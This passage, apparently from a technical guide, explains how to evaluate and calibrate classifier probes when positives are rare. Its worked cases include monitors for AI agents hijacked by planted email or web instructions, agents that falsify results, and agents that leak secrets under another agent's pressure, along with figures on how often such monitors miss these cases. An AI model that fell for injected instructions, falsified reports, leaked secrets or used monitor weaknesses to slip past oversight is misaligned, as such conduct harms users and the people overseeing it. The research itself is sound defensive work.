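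Flores and colleagues describe an equivalent method that extends to accuracy and to measures that penalize false positives and false negatives differently. They weight each test case by its class's share in deployment divided by that class's share in the test set. If the test set is balanced and positives make up 1% of deployment cases, each positive counts as 0.02 of a case and each negative as 1.98. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) applies the same idea to precision and F1, recalculating both at a chosen reference rate so that results from test sets with different class rates are comparable.

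Sampling noise is a bigger problem than the algebra. A threshold suited to rare positives produces very few false positives in a test set of ordinary size. In the running example, the threshold of 4.60 would produce about one among 1,000 negatives. If a researcher sees exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. At a 1% class rate, precision could then be anything from 47% to 99%, even if the true-positive rate were known exactly. Adding positives would not narrow this range, because the false-positive rate is estimated only from negatives. A balanced test set may therefore have too few negatives, even if it has plenty of cases overall.

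### Why the usual measures look fine

Accuracy, precision and F1 all depend on the class rate. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), so it is high only when both are. This is how the running example scores on a balanced test and in a population with 1% positives, with the threshold at a reported probability of 0.5 or 0.99:

| | Balanced test, 0.5 | Balanced test, 0.99 | 1% rate, 0.5 | 1% rate, 0.99 |
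|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.3% | 74.3% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| Precision | 93.3% | 99.8% | 12.4% | 80.2% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

On the balanced test, accuracy and F1 are both much higher with a threshold of 0.5 than with 0.99. When only 1% of examples are positive, both are higher with 0.99. A researcher who wants the best accuracy or F1 and tunes the threshold on balanced data would therefore choose the one that does worse in use.

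Accuracy at the default threshold is the same in both populations, because this probe happens to be right equally often on positives and negatives. That stability is misleading. When 1% of cases are positive, always predicting the negative class is 99% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the probe. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review that covers deepfake detectors, calls balanced-test accuracy "a poor deployment guide", and the results in the table support this.

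AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it stays the same when precision collapses. In the running example it is 0.983 in every row of the first table, whether precision is 93.3% or 1.4%. A precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, changes with the class rate, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) shows, so a curve drawn from a balanced test set describes only a balanced population.

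AUROC also averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1, so false-positive rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. When positives are rare, this is often the only range that matters.

Two probes with almost the same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of positives at the same low false-positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for falsification by AI agents on activations from the language model GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The running example, whose AUROC is 0.004 higher, would catch 75% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is rough because *AgentDecept* counts false alarms by turn and detections by run. A monitor in *From Probe Scores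 to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of positives at a threshold meant to keep the false-positive rate within 5%.

*PSA*, a forum post about classifiers that detect misalignment, recommends reporting the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that extracts a secret with certainty from one person in a thousand, and guesses for everyone else, can have the same AUROC as one that does slightly better than chance on everyone, but only the first is a serious threat. This is good advice for probes, though a test set needs several thousand negatives for the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate to be reasonably reliable.

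### Hijacked agents

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured how much this matters for detecting when an AI agent has started following instructions that an attacker planted in an email or web page. In eleven published evaluations of detectors for such attacks and other anomalies, positives made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

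None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested uses the agent's activations. Some use counts of tool calls, their sequence or the text of the session, one embeds each step with a separate text encoder, and one asks a language model to judge the agent's actions. So the results don't show how well probes separate the classes, but the way to calculate false alarms when positives are rare is the same for any detector.

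One of the detectors is a logistic regression on tool counts and ten features of the agent's behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold chosen to catch 80% of attacks in the training data, it caught 77.1% of attacks in the test data and flagged 19.2% of negatives. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 negatives, so about 80% of the flags were correct. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a 0.1% rate, it would be 0.4%.

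Abbasi and colleagues calculated their results for low attack rates by reweighting the full test set. In an earlier version of the study, they discarded positives to reach each attack rate, which made the confidence interval for this detector's average precision at a 2% attack rate 2.46 times as wide.

The choice of negatives made as much difference as the attack rate. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 0.117 if all negatives are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard. The formula is correct for either group, but changing the mix of negatives changes the distribution within the negative class, so label shift no longer describes the change.

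Another comparison in the study shows what AUROC leaves out. Abbasi and colleagues ran the language-model monitor with two different models on recorded agent sessions:

| Model behind the monitor | AUROC | Attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

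The two versions have nearly identical AUROCs and both catch about nine in ten attacks, but one has more than three times the precision of the other.

### Leaking agents

In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) set up conversations in which one AI agent presses another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as an access token. The second agent has orders not to share it but sometimes gives in. A logistic-regression probe reads that agent's activations just before each reply and predicts whether the reply will leak the secret. In training, Raghav weighted leaking and non-leaking calls (requests to the model) equally within each round, so the probe's default threshold would correspond to a 50% leak rate. He instead set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control conversations where nobody asked for the secret, so he needed only negatives to choose it.

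On test conversations with Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUROC was 0.98 when comparing calls from the same scenario and round. Of the 1,825 scored calls, 38 (2.1%) were leaks. The probe flagged 129 calls, of which 31 were real leaks, so its precision was 24%. It missed the other 7 leaks. With the same true-positive and false-positive rates, precision on a balanced test would have been 94%.

Even 2.1% is probably high for ordinary use, because the first agent asked for the secret in all of these conversations. If one call in a thousand were a leak and nothing else changed, precision would be 1.5%. Replies that share a secret with permission would also add false alarms. In further tests, the probe flagged nearly all permitted disclosures that came right after the agent had read the secret.

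The class rate also depends on whether the unit is a call or a conversation. Only 2.1% of calls were leaks, but 38 of the 89 test conversations (43%) contained one. In conversations where the agent never gave in, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls. That rate may be tolerable if each flag only sends one reply to a reviewer. However, these conversations had a median of 23 scored calls, and 30 of the 51 had at least one flag, so shutting down the agent after any flag would stop most of the agents that were following orders.

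Raghav therefore tried a stricter threshold that would flag only about one such conversation in twenty. Precision rose to 8 correct flags out of 13, but the probe caught only 8 of the 38 leaking calls. He chose this threshold using the test conversations, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

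## How is a probe corrected when the deployment rate is known?

An operator who knows how common positives are, for instance from labelling a random sample of recent traffic, can correct a balanced probe in three steps:

1. Take labelled cases that the probe did not train on, and fit a slope a and an offset c so that a × s + c is the right logit for those cases, where s is the probe's raw score.
2. Add the logit of the deployment rate and subtract the logit of the class rate among the cases used in step 1. If those cases are balanced, there is nothing to subtract.
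3. Turn the result into a probability and flag the case if it exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed positive.

Suppose that step 1 gives a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 0 on balanced data, that the deployment rate is 1%, and that a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. A case with a raw score of 6 has a calibrated logit of 3. Adding the logit of 1%, which is −4.60, gives −1.60, or a probability of 17%. This is above the threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, so the probe should flag the case.

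Step 2 subtracts the logit of the positive rate in the calibration cases, even if the probe's training data had a different rate, because the offset c corrects for the difference. For example, if a probe is trained on balanced data but calibrated on cases that are 20% positive, step 2 subtracts the logit of 20%.

If the operator only needs a yes or no, the probability is an unnecessary detour. With r for the deployment rate, the three steps flag a case when

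a × s + c + logit(r) > ln(F/M)

which is the same as

s > [ln(F/M) − logit(r) − c] / a

In the example, this puts the threshold on the raw score at 3.20. Changing the intercept and moving the threshold are two ways to make the same correction, and the main danger is doing both. Suppose one team subtracts 4.60 from a calibrated probe's logits to correct for a 1% rate, and another team then applies the 0.99 threshold meant for uncorrected outputs. The threshold on the raw score becomes 9.19. There, the running example, an idealised probe with normally distributed scores, would catch 6% of positives, compared with 49% if the correction were made only once.

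### Several classes, and discarded negatives

With more than two classes, the multiply-and-rescale rule of Saerens and colleagues replaces the logit shift. For example, a probe that sorts emails into ordinary mail, spam and phishing was trained on equal thirds, but the real shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. It assigns one email probabilities of 10% ordinary, 30% spam and 60% phishing. Dividing the real shares by one third gives multipliers of 2.7, 0.27 and 0.03. Multiplying the probe's probabilities by these and rescaling the results to sum to 100% gives 73% ordinary, 22% spam and 5% phishing.

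Unlike the two-class correction, the multiclass correction can change the order of the cases. If the probe gives one email 60% phishing and 40% ordinary, and another 60% phishing and 40% spam, the corrected probabilities of phishing are 1.6% and 14%. The second email is more suspicious because the probe gives it no chance of being ordinary mail, the most common class. A single threshold on the uncorrected phishing score can't separate the two emails.

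Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015) derived a version for people who balance their data by discarding negatives. If β is the share of negatives they keep and p the reported probability, the corrected probability is

βp / (1 − p + βp)

If one negative in 99 was kept, this formula corrects a reported 0.9 to 0.083, which matches the logit shift at a 1% rate. It needs only β, which the researcher chose. However, it restores the class rate of the original pool, so it is right for deployment only if the two rates match. If the pool was 5% positive and real traffic is 1% positive, the logits need a further shift of −1.65.

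Another option is to retrain at the new rates. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, compared retraining with correcting the outputs of image classifiers. Networks trained on a balanced set of 100 classes had an accuracy of 63.8% on a test set with very unequal classes. Correcting their outputs raised this to 69.1%, while a network trained on images sampled at the test set's rates reached 67.3%. They ran the retraining only once, so the 1.8-point gap is weak evidence that correction is better. For networks trained on unequal classes and tested on balanced ones, correction was 7 to 12 points more accurate than retraining on three datasets. Retraining also took far more computation in both cases.

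### Why calibration has to come first

The logit shift assumes that the probe is calibrated at its training rate, and miscalibration there can go unnoticed. If a probe's logits are twice as large as they should be, it outputs 6 when the correct logit is 3. In a balanced population, it then reports 99.8% when the true probability is 95.3%, which looks like a small error. Correcting for a 1% rate subtracts 4.60 from the logit. The correct logit becomes -1.60, or 17%, but the probe's becomes 1.40, or 80%. The error grows because the sigmoid is nearly flat close to 1, so large logits give similar probabilities. The shift moves them to the steep part of the curve, where the same difference in logits makes a larger difference in probability.

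Correcting for the deployment rate without calibrating first produces many more false alarms. If the logits in the running example were doubled and an operator corrected them for a 1% rate without calibrating, then flagged every case with a probability above 0.5, 100,000 cases would produce 769 true alarms and about 1,160 false ones. With calibrated logits, the figures are 487 and 120. Calibration also has to come before the shift. Halving the logit afterward halves the offset along with the score, which gives (6 − 4.60)/2 = 0.70, or 67%.

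Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, found the same effect in random forests. They discarded 97% of the negatives from simulated data and trained two forests that differed only in how many variables each tree could choose from at each split. Before correction, the forests' average predictions were almost identical, and their highest predictions were 0.984 and 0.952. After Dal Pozzolo's correction, the averages differed by 4.9%, and the highest predictions were 0.649 and 0.373. On wildfire records from part of Alberta, they varied that setting and the share of negatives kept. Neither should affect the estimated total number of fires, but the largest estimate was over 40% above the smallest.

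Probes with more weights than training examples tend to have inflated logits, since only the penalty limits their weights. The medical probes of Mishra and colleagues are of this kind. Even after Platt scaling, which fits the slope and offset of step 1, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style had a calibration error above 0.05, a common upper limit for good calibration. Isotonic regression, which can fit any non-decreasing step function, left an average error of 0.234, against 0.135 for Platt scaling, probably because it overfitted the small calibration set. With a few hundred held-out cases, two parameters are about as many as one can fit reliably.

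Temperature scaling, a popular way to calibrate neural networks, isn't enough here because its one parameter divides every logit by the same number and it adds no offset. A probe that reports 0.5 where 70% of balanced cases are positive needs an offset of 0.85. Temperature scaling can't correct it, because the logit of 0.5 is 0 and dividing 0 leaves it unchanged. Sipka and colleagues cite earlier work in which temperature scaling was unsuitable before a correction for class rates until an offset was added for each class. In their own test with balanced training, calibrating with offsets first raised the corrected accuracy from 69.1% to about 70.7%. With unequal training classes, the same calibration often lowered accuracy. They suspect that it overfitted its many offsets, whereas a two-class probe has only one offset to fit.

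Replacing the probe with a language model wouldn't avoid this step. McKenzie and colleagues found that most of the prompted and fine-tuned language models they compared with their probes were relatively poorly calibrated.

### Matching the average to the known rate

The operator can also use a known rate by collecting unlabelled cases from deployment and adding a constant to every logit, chosen so that the average corrected probability equals the rate. If label shift holds and the probe is calibrated, this constant is the same as the offset in step 2. If the two differ, at least one of those assumptions is wrong, so it is worth comparing the average corrected probability with the known rate even when using the step 2 offset.

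If the running example's logits are doubled, adding −4.60 to correct for a 1% deployment rate gives an average probability of about 2.25%, more than twice the true rate. Making the average match the true rate requires adding −7.57 instead.

| Raw score | True probability | After adding −4.60 | After matching the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 17% | 80% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.6% | 92% |

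The corrected probabilities now have the right total, but they are too low for low scores and too high for high scores. The corrected curve has to cross the true one somewhere, and it happens to do so at 6.

A known rate therefore doesn't determine the correction. In *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, Tasche (2025) explains that without labels from deployment, many different transformations of the scores can give the required average. He compared eight of them on an invented credit score with 17 grades, a training rate of 1% and a target rate of 5%. He chose a target distribution of scores that no mixture of the two training classes could produce, so label shift could not hold. The label-shift formula gave an average of 6.0% instead of 5%. Adding a constant chosen to match the target gave 5.0%, as did several methods that assigned different probabilities to individual cases.

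To choose among them, Tasche also requires the probabilities to imply the same AUROC that the score had in training. The implied AUROC is the one the score would have if the probabilities were true, and it can be computed from unlabelled cases. The score's AUROC in training was 0.802, but the probabilities with the fitted constant implied 0.932, which is much better separation. Tasche matched both the 5% rate and the AUROC by fitting a slope as well as an offset.

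The example has no true labels, so it shows how far the methods disagree but not which is most accurate. The idea still suits probes. For the doubled logits above, a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −4.60 meet both conditions, so an operator could in principle find the right correction from the AUROC on balanced data, the known rate and unlabelled traffic. Tasche warns that a solution may not exist or may not be unique.

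Getting the average probability right can also make decisions worse if the rule that acts on the probabilities is bad. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two models that predict whether a lung cancer patient will die within two years. The models came from one group of patients and already had Platt scaling applied. They tested the models on another group of 123 patients, of whom 28 died. In each of 200 random splits, they used 31 patients to fit a constant to the observed death rate, 31 to set thresholds and 61 to evaluate the result.

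The thresholds came from conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers meant to include the right one for at least 90% of patients. The system released a patient without human review if "survives" was the only answer in the set. Before the correction, the model based on clinical data released nobody. After it, only 42.5% of patients needed review, but the system released 39% of those who later died. The share of patients whose set included the right answer fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%.

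The 90% target covers all patients together. Since 22.8% of them died, a system could meet it while excluding the right answer for up to 44% of the deaths. I think this rule is more to blame than the correction, because it gives a missed death no more weight than any other error, which step 3 is meant to prevent. Among the patients who died, the second model, based on features of their scans, released about as many after the correction as before it. The constant was also a rough estimate, since 7 deaths among 31 patients are compatible with a death rate from about 10% to 41%.

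### Fitting the correction on real traffic

With enough labelled cases at the deployment rate, the operator can fit the slope and offset on those and skip step 2. This fit corrects for the class rate and any other error that a straight line on the logit scale can represent, and it doesn't depend on label shift. However, it can require a lot of labelling, since at a 1% rate the operator has to label about 10,000 cases to get 100 positives.

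People use the name "Platt scaling" for two different methods. Some fit the line to the raw score or logit, and others fit it to the predicted probability. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) prove in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that the version fitted to probabilities cannot correct a classifier that is perfectly calibrated on its balanced data. The right correction adds a constant to the logit, which is not a linear function of the probability. At a 1% deployment rate, reported probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 should be corrected to 50% and 91%. They are only 0.009 apart, so a line steep enough to separate them would be far too steep elsewhere.

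The same version works if the classifier distorts its probabilities by pulling them towards 0.5 along a sigmoid curve, as boosted trees and random forests do to some extent. For other classifiers, Phelps and colleagues recommend using the logit as the input and, with enough data, replacing the straight line with a smooth curve (a generalised additive model).

They tested these options in a simulation where they knew every true probability. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared, in percentage points) at a class rate of 2.08%, with 100,000 cases to fit the correction:

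| Classifier on balanced data | Logit shift only | Platt on probability | Platt on logit | Smooth curve on logit | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Pulled towards 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Pushed towards 0 and 1 | 5.69 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Calibrated, with random errors | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

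No method beats the logit shift alone on a perfect classifier, but on an overconfident one its typical error is nearly three times the class rate. Platt scaling on the logit is at or near the best in every case except the overconfident one, where Phelps and colleagues distorted the probabilities in a way that no straight line on the logit scale can undo. If a probe's logits are only too large by a constant factor, a straight line corrects them exactly.

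The smooth curve needs a lot of data. At a class rate of 0.22%, 100,000 cases contain about 220 positives, and with that many, the curve's error for the perfect classifier was 2.5 times the straight line's. Few people who train probes have even that many positives from real traffic.

Phelps and colleagues also tried the methods on a small neural network, which is closer to a probe. It classified forest cover from ten variables. Only 7.1% of cases were positive, and they trained it on all the positives but only a tenth of the negatives. Total cross-entropy on the test set, where lower is better, was 493 for Platt scaling on the logit, 500 for the logit shift alone, 519 for isotonic regression and 523 for Platt scaling on the probability. The logit shift alone probably did so well because they had stopped training early to avoid overfitting. I wouldn't expect it to do as well for a probe with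 thousands of weights and a few hundred examples.

The calibration step should take the probe's raw score, never the sigmoid output. Most people will have a modest balanced held-out set and a known deployment rate, so the three steps are the sensible default. A few hundred labelled positives from real traffic would justify fitting the line on that traffic instead.

### When the rate is only roughly known

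Because the rate enters as a single added term, a score is easy to recompute for several rates. A case with a calibrated logit of 5 on balanced data has a probability of 13% if the deployment rate is 0.1%, 31% at 0.3%, 60% at 1% and 82% at 3%. These probabilities differ widely, but the decision may be the same at all four rates. The case is worth flagging if the logit of the rate is above ln(F/M) − 5, where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, this means any rate above 0.034%, or about 1 in 3,000. For a case with a logit of 2, the decision changes at a rate of 0.67%, which is between 0.1% and 3%, so the operator needs a more precise estimate of the rate.

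If a single number is needed, the rates should be averaged before the correction. Suppose 0.1% and 3% are equally plausible. Their average is 1.55%, which gives the first case a probability of 70%. Averaging the two corrected probabilities, 13% and 82%, would instead give about 48%. That is too low because a high score is more likely when positives are common, so the score is evidence for the higher rate.

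Comparing two probes when the rate is uncertain requires averaging over many cases and many rates. Flores and colleagues propose that the user set a lower and an upper bound on the rate and a fixed ratio of costs. For each rate in between, the user corrects the probabilities, applies the threshold and adds up the benefit of the correct decisions, weighting positives and negatives by their costs and their shares at that rate. A probe's score is the average of these totals over the range. The method spreads the rates evenly in log-odds, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. Spreading the rates evenly on the ordinary scale would put about nine tenths of the weight above 1 in 1,000.

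The average over a range of rates can be computed without repeating the calculation at each rate, because each case has a single rate at which its decision changes, like the 0.034% above. A positive is counted as correct over the part of the range above that rate, where the probe flags it, and a negative over the part below. Adding these parts up gives a formula close to cross-entropy, with each score clipped to the range. Ordinary cross-entropy is the same kind of average over every possible rate, including rates that no deployment will have.

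This average penalises poor calibration. The copy of the running example with doubled logits has the same AUROC as the original but scores lower, because its threshold is wrong at every rate except the one where the costs and the class rate cancel out. Flores and colleagues used the method on predictions of in-hospital death. The model had a higher AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for the first group and barely for the second. Both effects are measured in the same units, so one can see how much of the benefit of better ranking is lost to poor calibration. Flores and colleagues caution that the public data contained too few African American patients to support conclusions about the full dataset.

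## How can the deployment rate be estimated without labels?

An operator can estimate the deployment rate from a probe's scores on unlabelled cases, because positives and negatives have different score distributions. Under label shift, the deployment scores are a mixture of the two distributions found in held-out labelled data, and only the proportions are unknown. The simplest methods estimate those proportions from the number of cases the probe flags, while others use every score. The operator can then put the estimated rate into the correction for a known rate.

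### Counting flags

The share of traffic that a probe flags is usually a bad estimate of the rate. In the running example, the default threshold of 0.5 flags 93.3% of positives and 6.7% of negatives. At a 1% rate it therefore flags 7.55% of traffic, and most of those flags are false alarms. But the operator knows both percentages from labelled data, and the share flagged depends on them and on the deployment rate r:

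share flagged = r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR

Solving for r gives

r = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example this is (0.0755 − 0.0668)/(0.9332 − 0.0668), or 1%.

The formula uses only the true-positive and false-positive rates at one threshold, so it works even if the probabilities are badly calibrated. Doubling every logit, for instance, changes the probabilities but leaves the same cases above 0.5. The two rates must be measured on held-out cases. An overfitted probe produces fewer false positives on its training data than on new data, and using that lower rate in the formula would overestimate how many of the flags in deployment are real positives.

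With more than two classes there is one equation for each. Suppose the probe that sorts emails into ordinary mail, spam and phishing makes these predictions on held-out data:

| Predicted class | Ordinary mail | Spam | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Spam | 8% | 80% | 30% |
| Phishing | 2% | 10% | 60% |

In deployment, the probe labels 82% of emails ordinary, 14.7% spam and 3.3% phishing. The 3.3% must equal 2% of the ordinary share plus 10% of the spam share plus 60% of the phishing share, and the percentages labeled ordinary and spam give similar equations. Solving the three equations gives 90% ordinary mail, 9% spam and 1% phishing.

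Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) generalise this method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They solve for the ratio of each class's deployment rate to its training rate, which is the multiplier that the multiclass correction needs. They prove that the estimates converge on the true ratios as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, provided that label shift holds, the training data include every class that occurs in deployment, and the table of predictions (the confusion matrix) is invertible. Invertibility ensures that the equations have only one solution. For two classes, it just means that the true-positive and false-positive rates differ. Epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966.

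In a finite sample, the formula can give a negative rate. Among 1,000 cases from the running example, the probe flags about 75 on average, and it would flag about 67 if there were no positives. Roughly one sample in seven contains 66 flags or fewer, which puts the estimate below zero. A common fix is to replace negative estimates with zero. Sipka and colleagues instead choose the valid rates that make the observed predictions most probable. With two classes this also gives zero, but with more classes it adjusts the other rates to fit. Using a rate of zero in the correction would make every corrected probability zero, because the logit of zero is minus infinity, so an upper confidence limit on the rate is more useful.

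### Maximum likelihood

Counting treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.999 alike. The method of Saerens and colleagues uses the difference between them. It looks for the rate that makes the observed scores most probable, and it finds it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general algorithm for fitting models when part of the data is missing. The missing part here is the labels. With t for the training rate and p for the probe's original probability, the algorithm sets r to t and then repeats two steps:

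1. Correct every case's probability for the current r: p′ = (r/t) p / [(r/t) p + ((1 − r)/(1 − t)) (1 − p)].
2. Set r to the average of the corrected probabilities.

Step 1 always starts from the original probabilities, since correcting the already corrected ones would count the shift twice. The next table gives the results for the running example at a true rate of 1%, with a sample large enough to ignore chance:

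| Round | Estimated rate | Corrected probability of a case scored 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 10.7% | 52% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 26% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 16% |
| 4 | 1.44% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.21% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 1.01% | 8.4% |

The first estimate, 10.7%, is the average of the uncorrected outputs. Correcting for a rate of 10.7% lowers all the probabilities, and their new, lower average becomes the next estimate. Repeating this correction lowers the estimate until it settles at 1%, because the probabilities corrected for a 1% rate have an average of 1%.

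Saerens and colleagues never needed more than five rounds on their main test problem, but here five rounds leave the estimate a fifth too high. Stopping when the rate no longer changes is safer than stopping after a fixed number of rounds. Saerens and colleagues also warned that the algorithm might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) ruled this out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* by proving that the log-likelihood is concave in the rates, so any local maximum is also global.

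Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on balanced classes and compared EM with counting. On artificial data with a true rate of 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and counting 18.1%. When the true rate was 90%, EM estimated 85.6% and counting 80.9%, so both methods erred towards the training rate. On three medical datasets with a true rate of 20%, the EM estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8% and the counting estimates from 21.5% to 31.3%. EM was closer to the true rate on two of the three datasets.

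The comparison puts counting at a slight disadvantage, because they measured the networks' error rates on the training set. The quality of the classifier mattered more than the amount of unlabelled data. Cutting the training set from 1,000 cases to 100 raised the average estimate for a true rate of 20% from about 22% to 24% with EM and from 25% to 28% with counting. Changing the size of the unlabelled test set made little difference. They tested no rate below 10%.

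### Why maximum likelihood needs calibrated probabilities

EM averages the probabilities, so errors in them can bias its estimate. If the logits in the running example are twice as large as they should be, EM converges on 3.2% however much traffic it uses, while counting still gives the correct 1%. EM's estimate is too high because many of the negatives that score above 0.5 now have probabilities close to 1, and correcting for a low rate reduces these too little.

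Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling isn't enough here either. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, it left the average predicted probabilities noticeably different from the true class shares. They added a constant for each class, which they call bias correction. EM then outperformed two methods based on the confusion matrix on handwritten digits, photographs and retinal scans. For two classes, their calibration is the same as Platt scaling on the logit, so a probe that has already been through the first step of the correction for a known rate needs no further calibration.

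Their other improvement is to set t, the training rate in step 1 of the algorithm, to the average output on held-out training data. Suppose every logit in the running example is too high by 1, so that the average output on balanced data is 0.55. If the deployment traffic is also balanced, an operator who sets t to 50% will see the estimate rise to 55% in the first round and further after that, although nothing has changed. Setting t to 55% keeps the estimate at 55%. That isn't the true rate, but its ratio to t is 1, so the probabilities don't change. Alexandari and colleagues prove that, when the data hasn't changed, EM leaves the rate at t only if t is the average output. When they set t to the class's share of the labels instead and left out the bias correction, EM performed poorly and sometimes did harm.

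After Platt scaling, both definitions of t give the same number, because fitting an offset by minimising cross-entropy makes the average prediction equal to the share of positives in the calibration data.

### How the two methods are related

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that counting is a special case of maximum likelihood. In the running example, each output can be replaced by the share of positives on its side of the threshold in the balanced data, which is 93.3% for flagged cases and 6.7% for the rest. These two values are calibrated by construction, and running EM on them gives the same answer as the counting formula, as long as that formula gives a rate between 0 and 1. This crude calibration makes counting robust, but counting is imprecise because it uses only which side of the threshold each score is on.

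In the running example, with 1,000 unlabelled cases at a 1% rate, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.96 percentage points for counting and 0.45 for maximum likelihood with exact probabilities. Counting would need about 4.5 times as many cases to be as precise. Garg and colleagues found a similar advantage on simulated data and images, where the mean squared error of maximum likelihood was 2 to 10 times lower than that of counting, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage disappeared when they gave EM a version of the counting method's coarse predictions, so the extra precision comes from the finer scores rather than the algorithm.

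They also split the error of maximum likelihood into a sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled cases, and an error from miscalibration, which doesn't shrink as cases are added. For a classifier with two outputs, they show that the second error is proportional to the calibration error and to the distance of the deployment rate from 50%. A balanced probe for a rare property is close to the worst case, because its deployment rate is almost as far from 50% as possible. Suppose the probe reported 98% for every flagged case and 2% for every other one, where the correct values are 93.3% and 6.7%. At a true rate of 1%, maximum likelihood would give an estimate of 5.8%. With millions of unlabelled cases and a probe that is only roughly calibrated, counting may well be the better choice.

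Later tests have mostly confirmed that calibration matters. In *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) tested EM on a large text collection with several types of classifier and many sizes of shift. They did so because EM had brought no measurable improvement in their earlier work on document review. EM improved both the estimated rates and the probabilities when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated, conditions that a calibrated two-class probe meets. With more classes or uncalibrated classifiers, it often failed to converge and made both worse.

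Esuli and colleagues also point out that the average corrected probability must match the estimated rate for the probabilities to be calibrated, but that a match doesn't guarantee calibration. EM always produces this match, as it did in the example above, where it converged on 3.2%. Comparing the two therefore doesn't test calibration when the rate comes from EM.

EM can also fail because of how the training cases were chosen. Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022), in *Active learning and the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker algorithm*, tested EM on classifiers trained by active learning, which uses the classifier's scores to choose the cases people label next. EM did not improve the probabilities, which Molinari and colleagues attribute to the kind of examples active learning selects, not to the size of the change in class rates. Choosing cases by score changes the distribution within each class,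 so the label shift assumption no longer holds.

### Newer estimators

EM with bias-corrected calibration is still the standard baseline for new methods, and two recent ones change different parts of it. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adds a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class rates. With this prior, step 2 of the algorithm adds imaginary cases to each class before computing the rates. An earlier method added the same number to every class, while Hu and Barria re-estimate the number for each class in every round. They also give an online version that updates the rates after each new case instead of rescoring a whole batch.

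They measured the gap between estimated and true rates by KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree. On image datasets with 100 or more classes, the batch version reduced the divergence by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods, and the online version by up to 12%. The effect on classification was small. In one setting with 100 classes, the divergence was 0.190 for EM, 0.103 for the earlier Dirichlet method and 0.079 for the new one, while accuracy was 63.4%, 63.2% and 63.3% respectively. A prior is most useful when many classes have only a few cases each. It would probably help less for a probe with two classes and thousands of cases, where there is only one rate to estimate.

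*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces the repeated averaging with a running count. The method accepts the classifier's most confident predictions and uses the class shares among them as a first estimate. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction for the current estimate, and adds the most probable class to the count. Lastly, it corrects all the predictions using the resulting estimate and counts the most probable classes again.

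They compared this with EM and a regularised form of confusion-matrix estimation on photographs in ten classes. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated rate ratios, multiplied by 1,000, for test sets in which a few classes dominate and 2,500 labelled cases for calibration:

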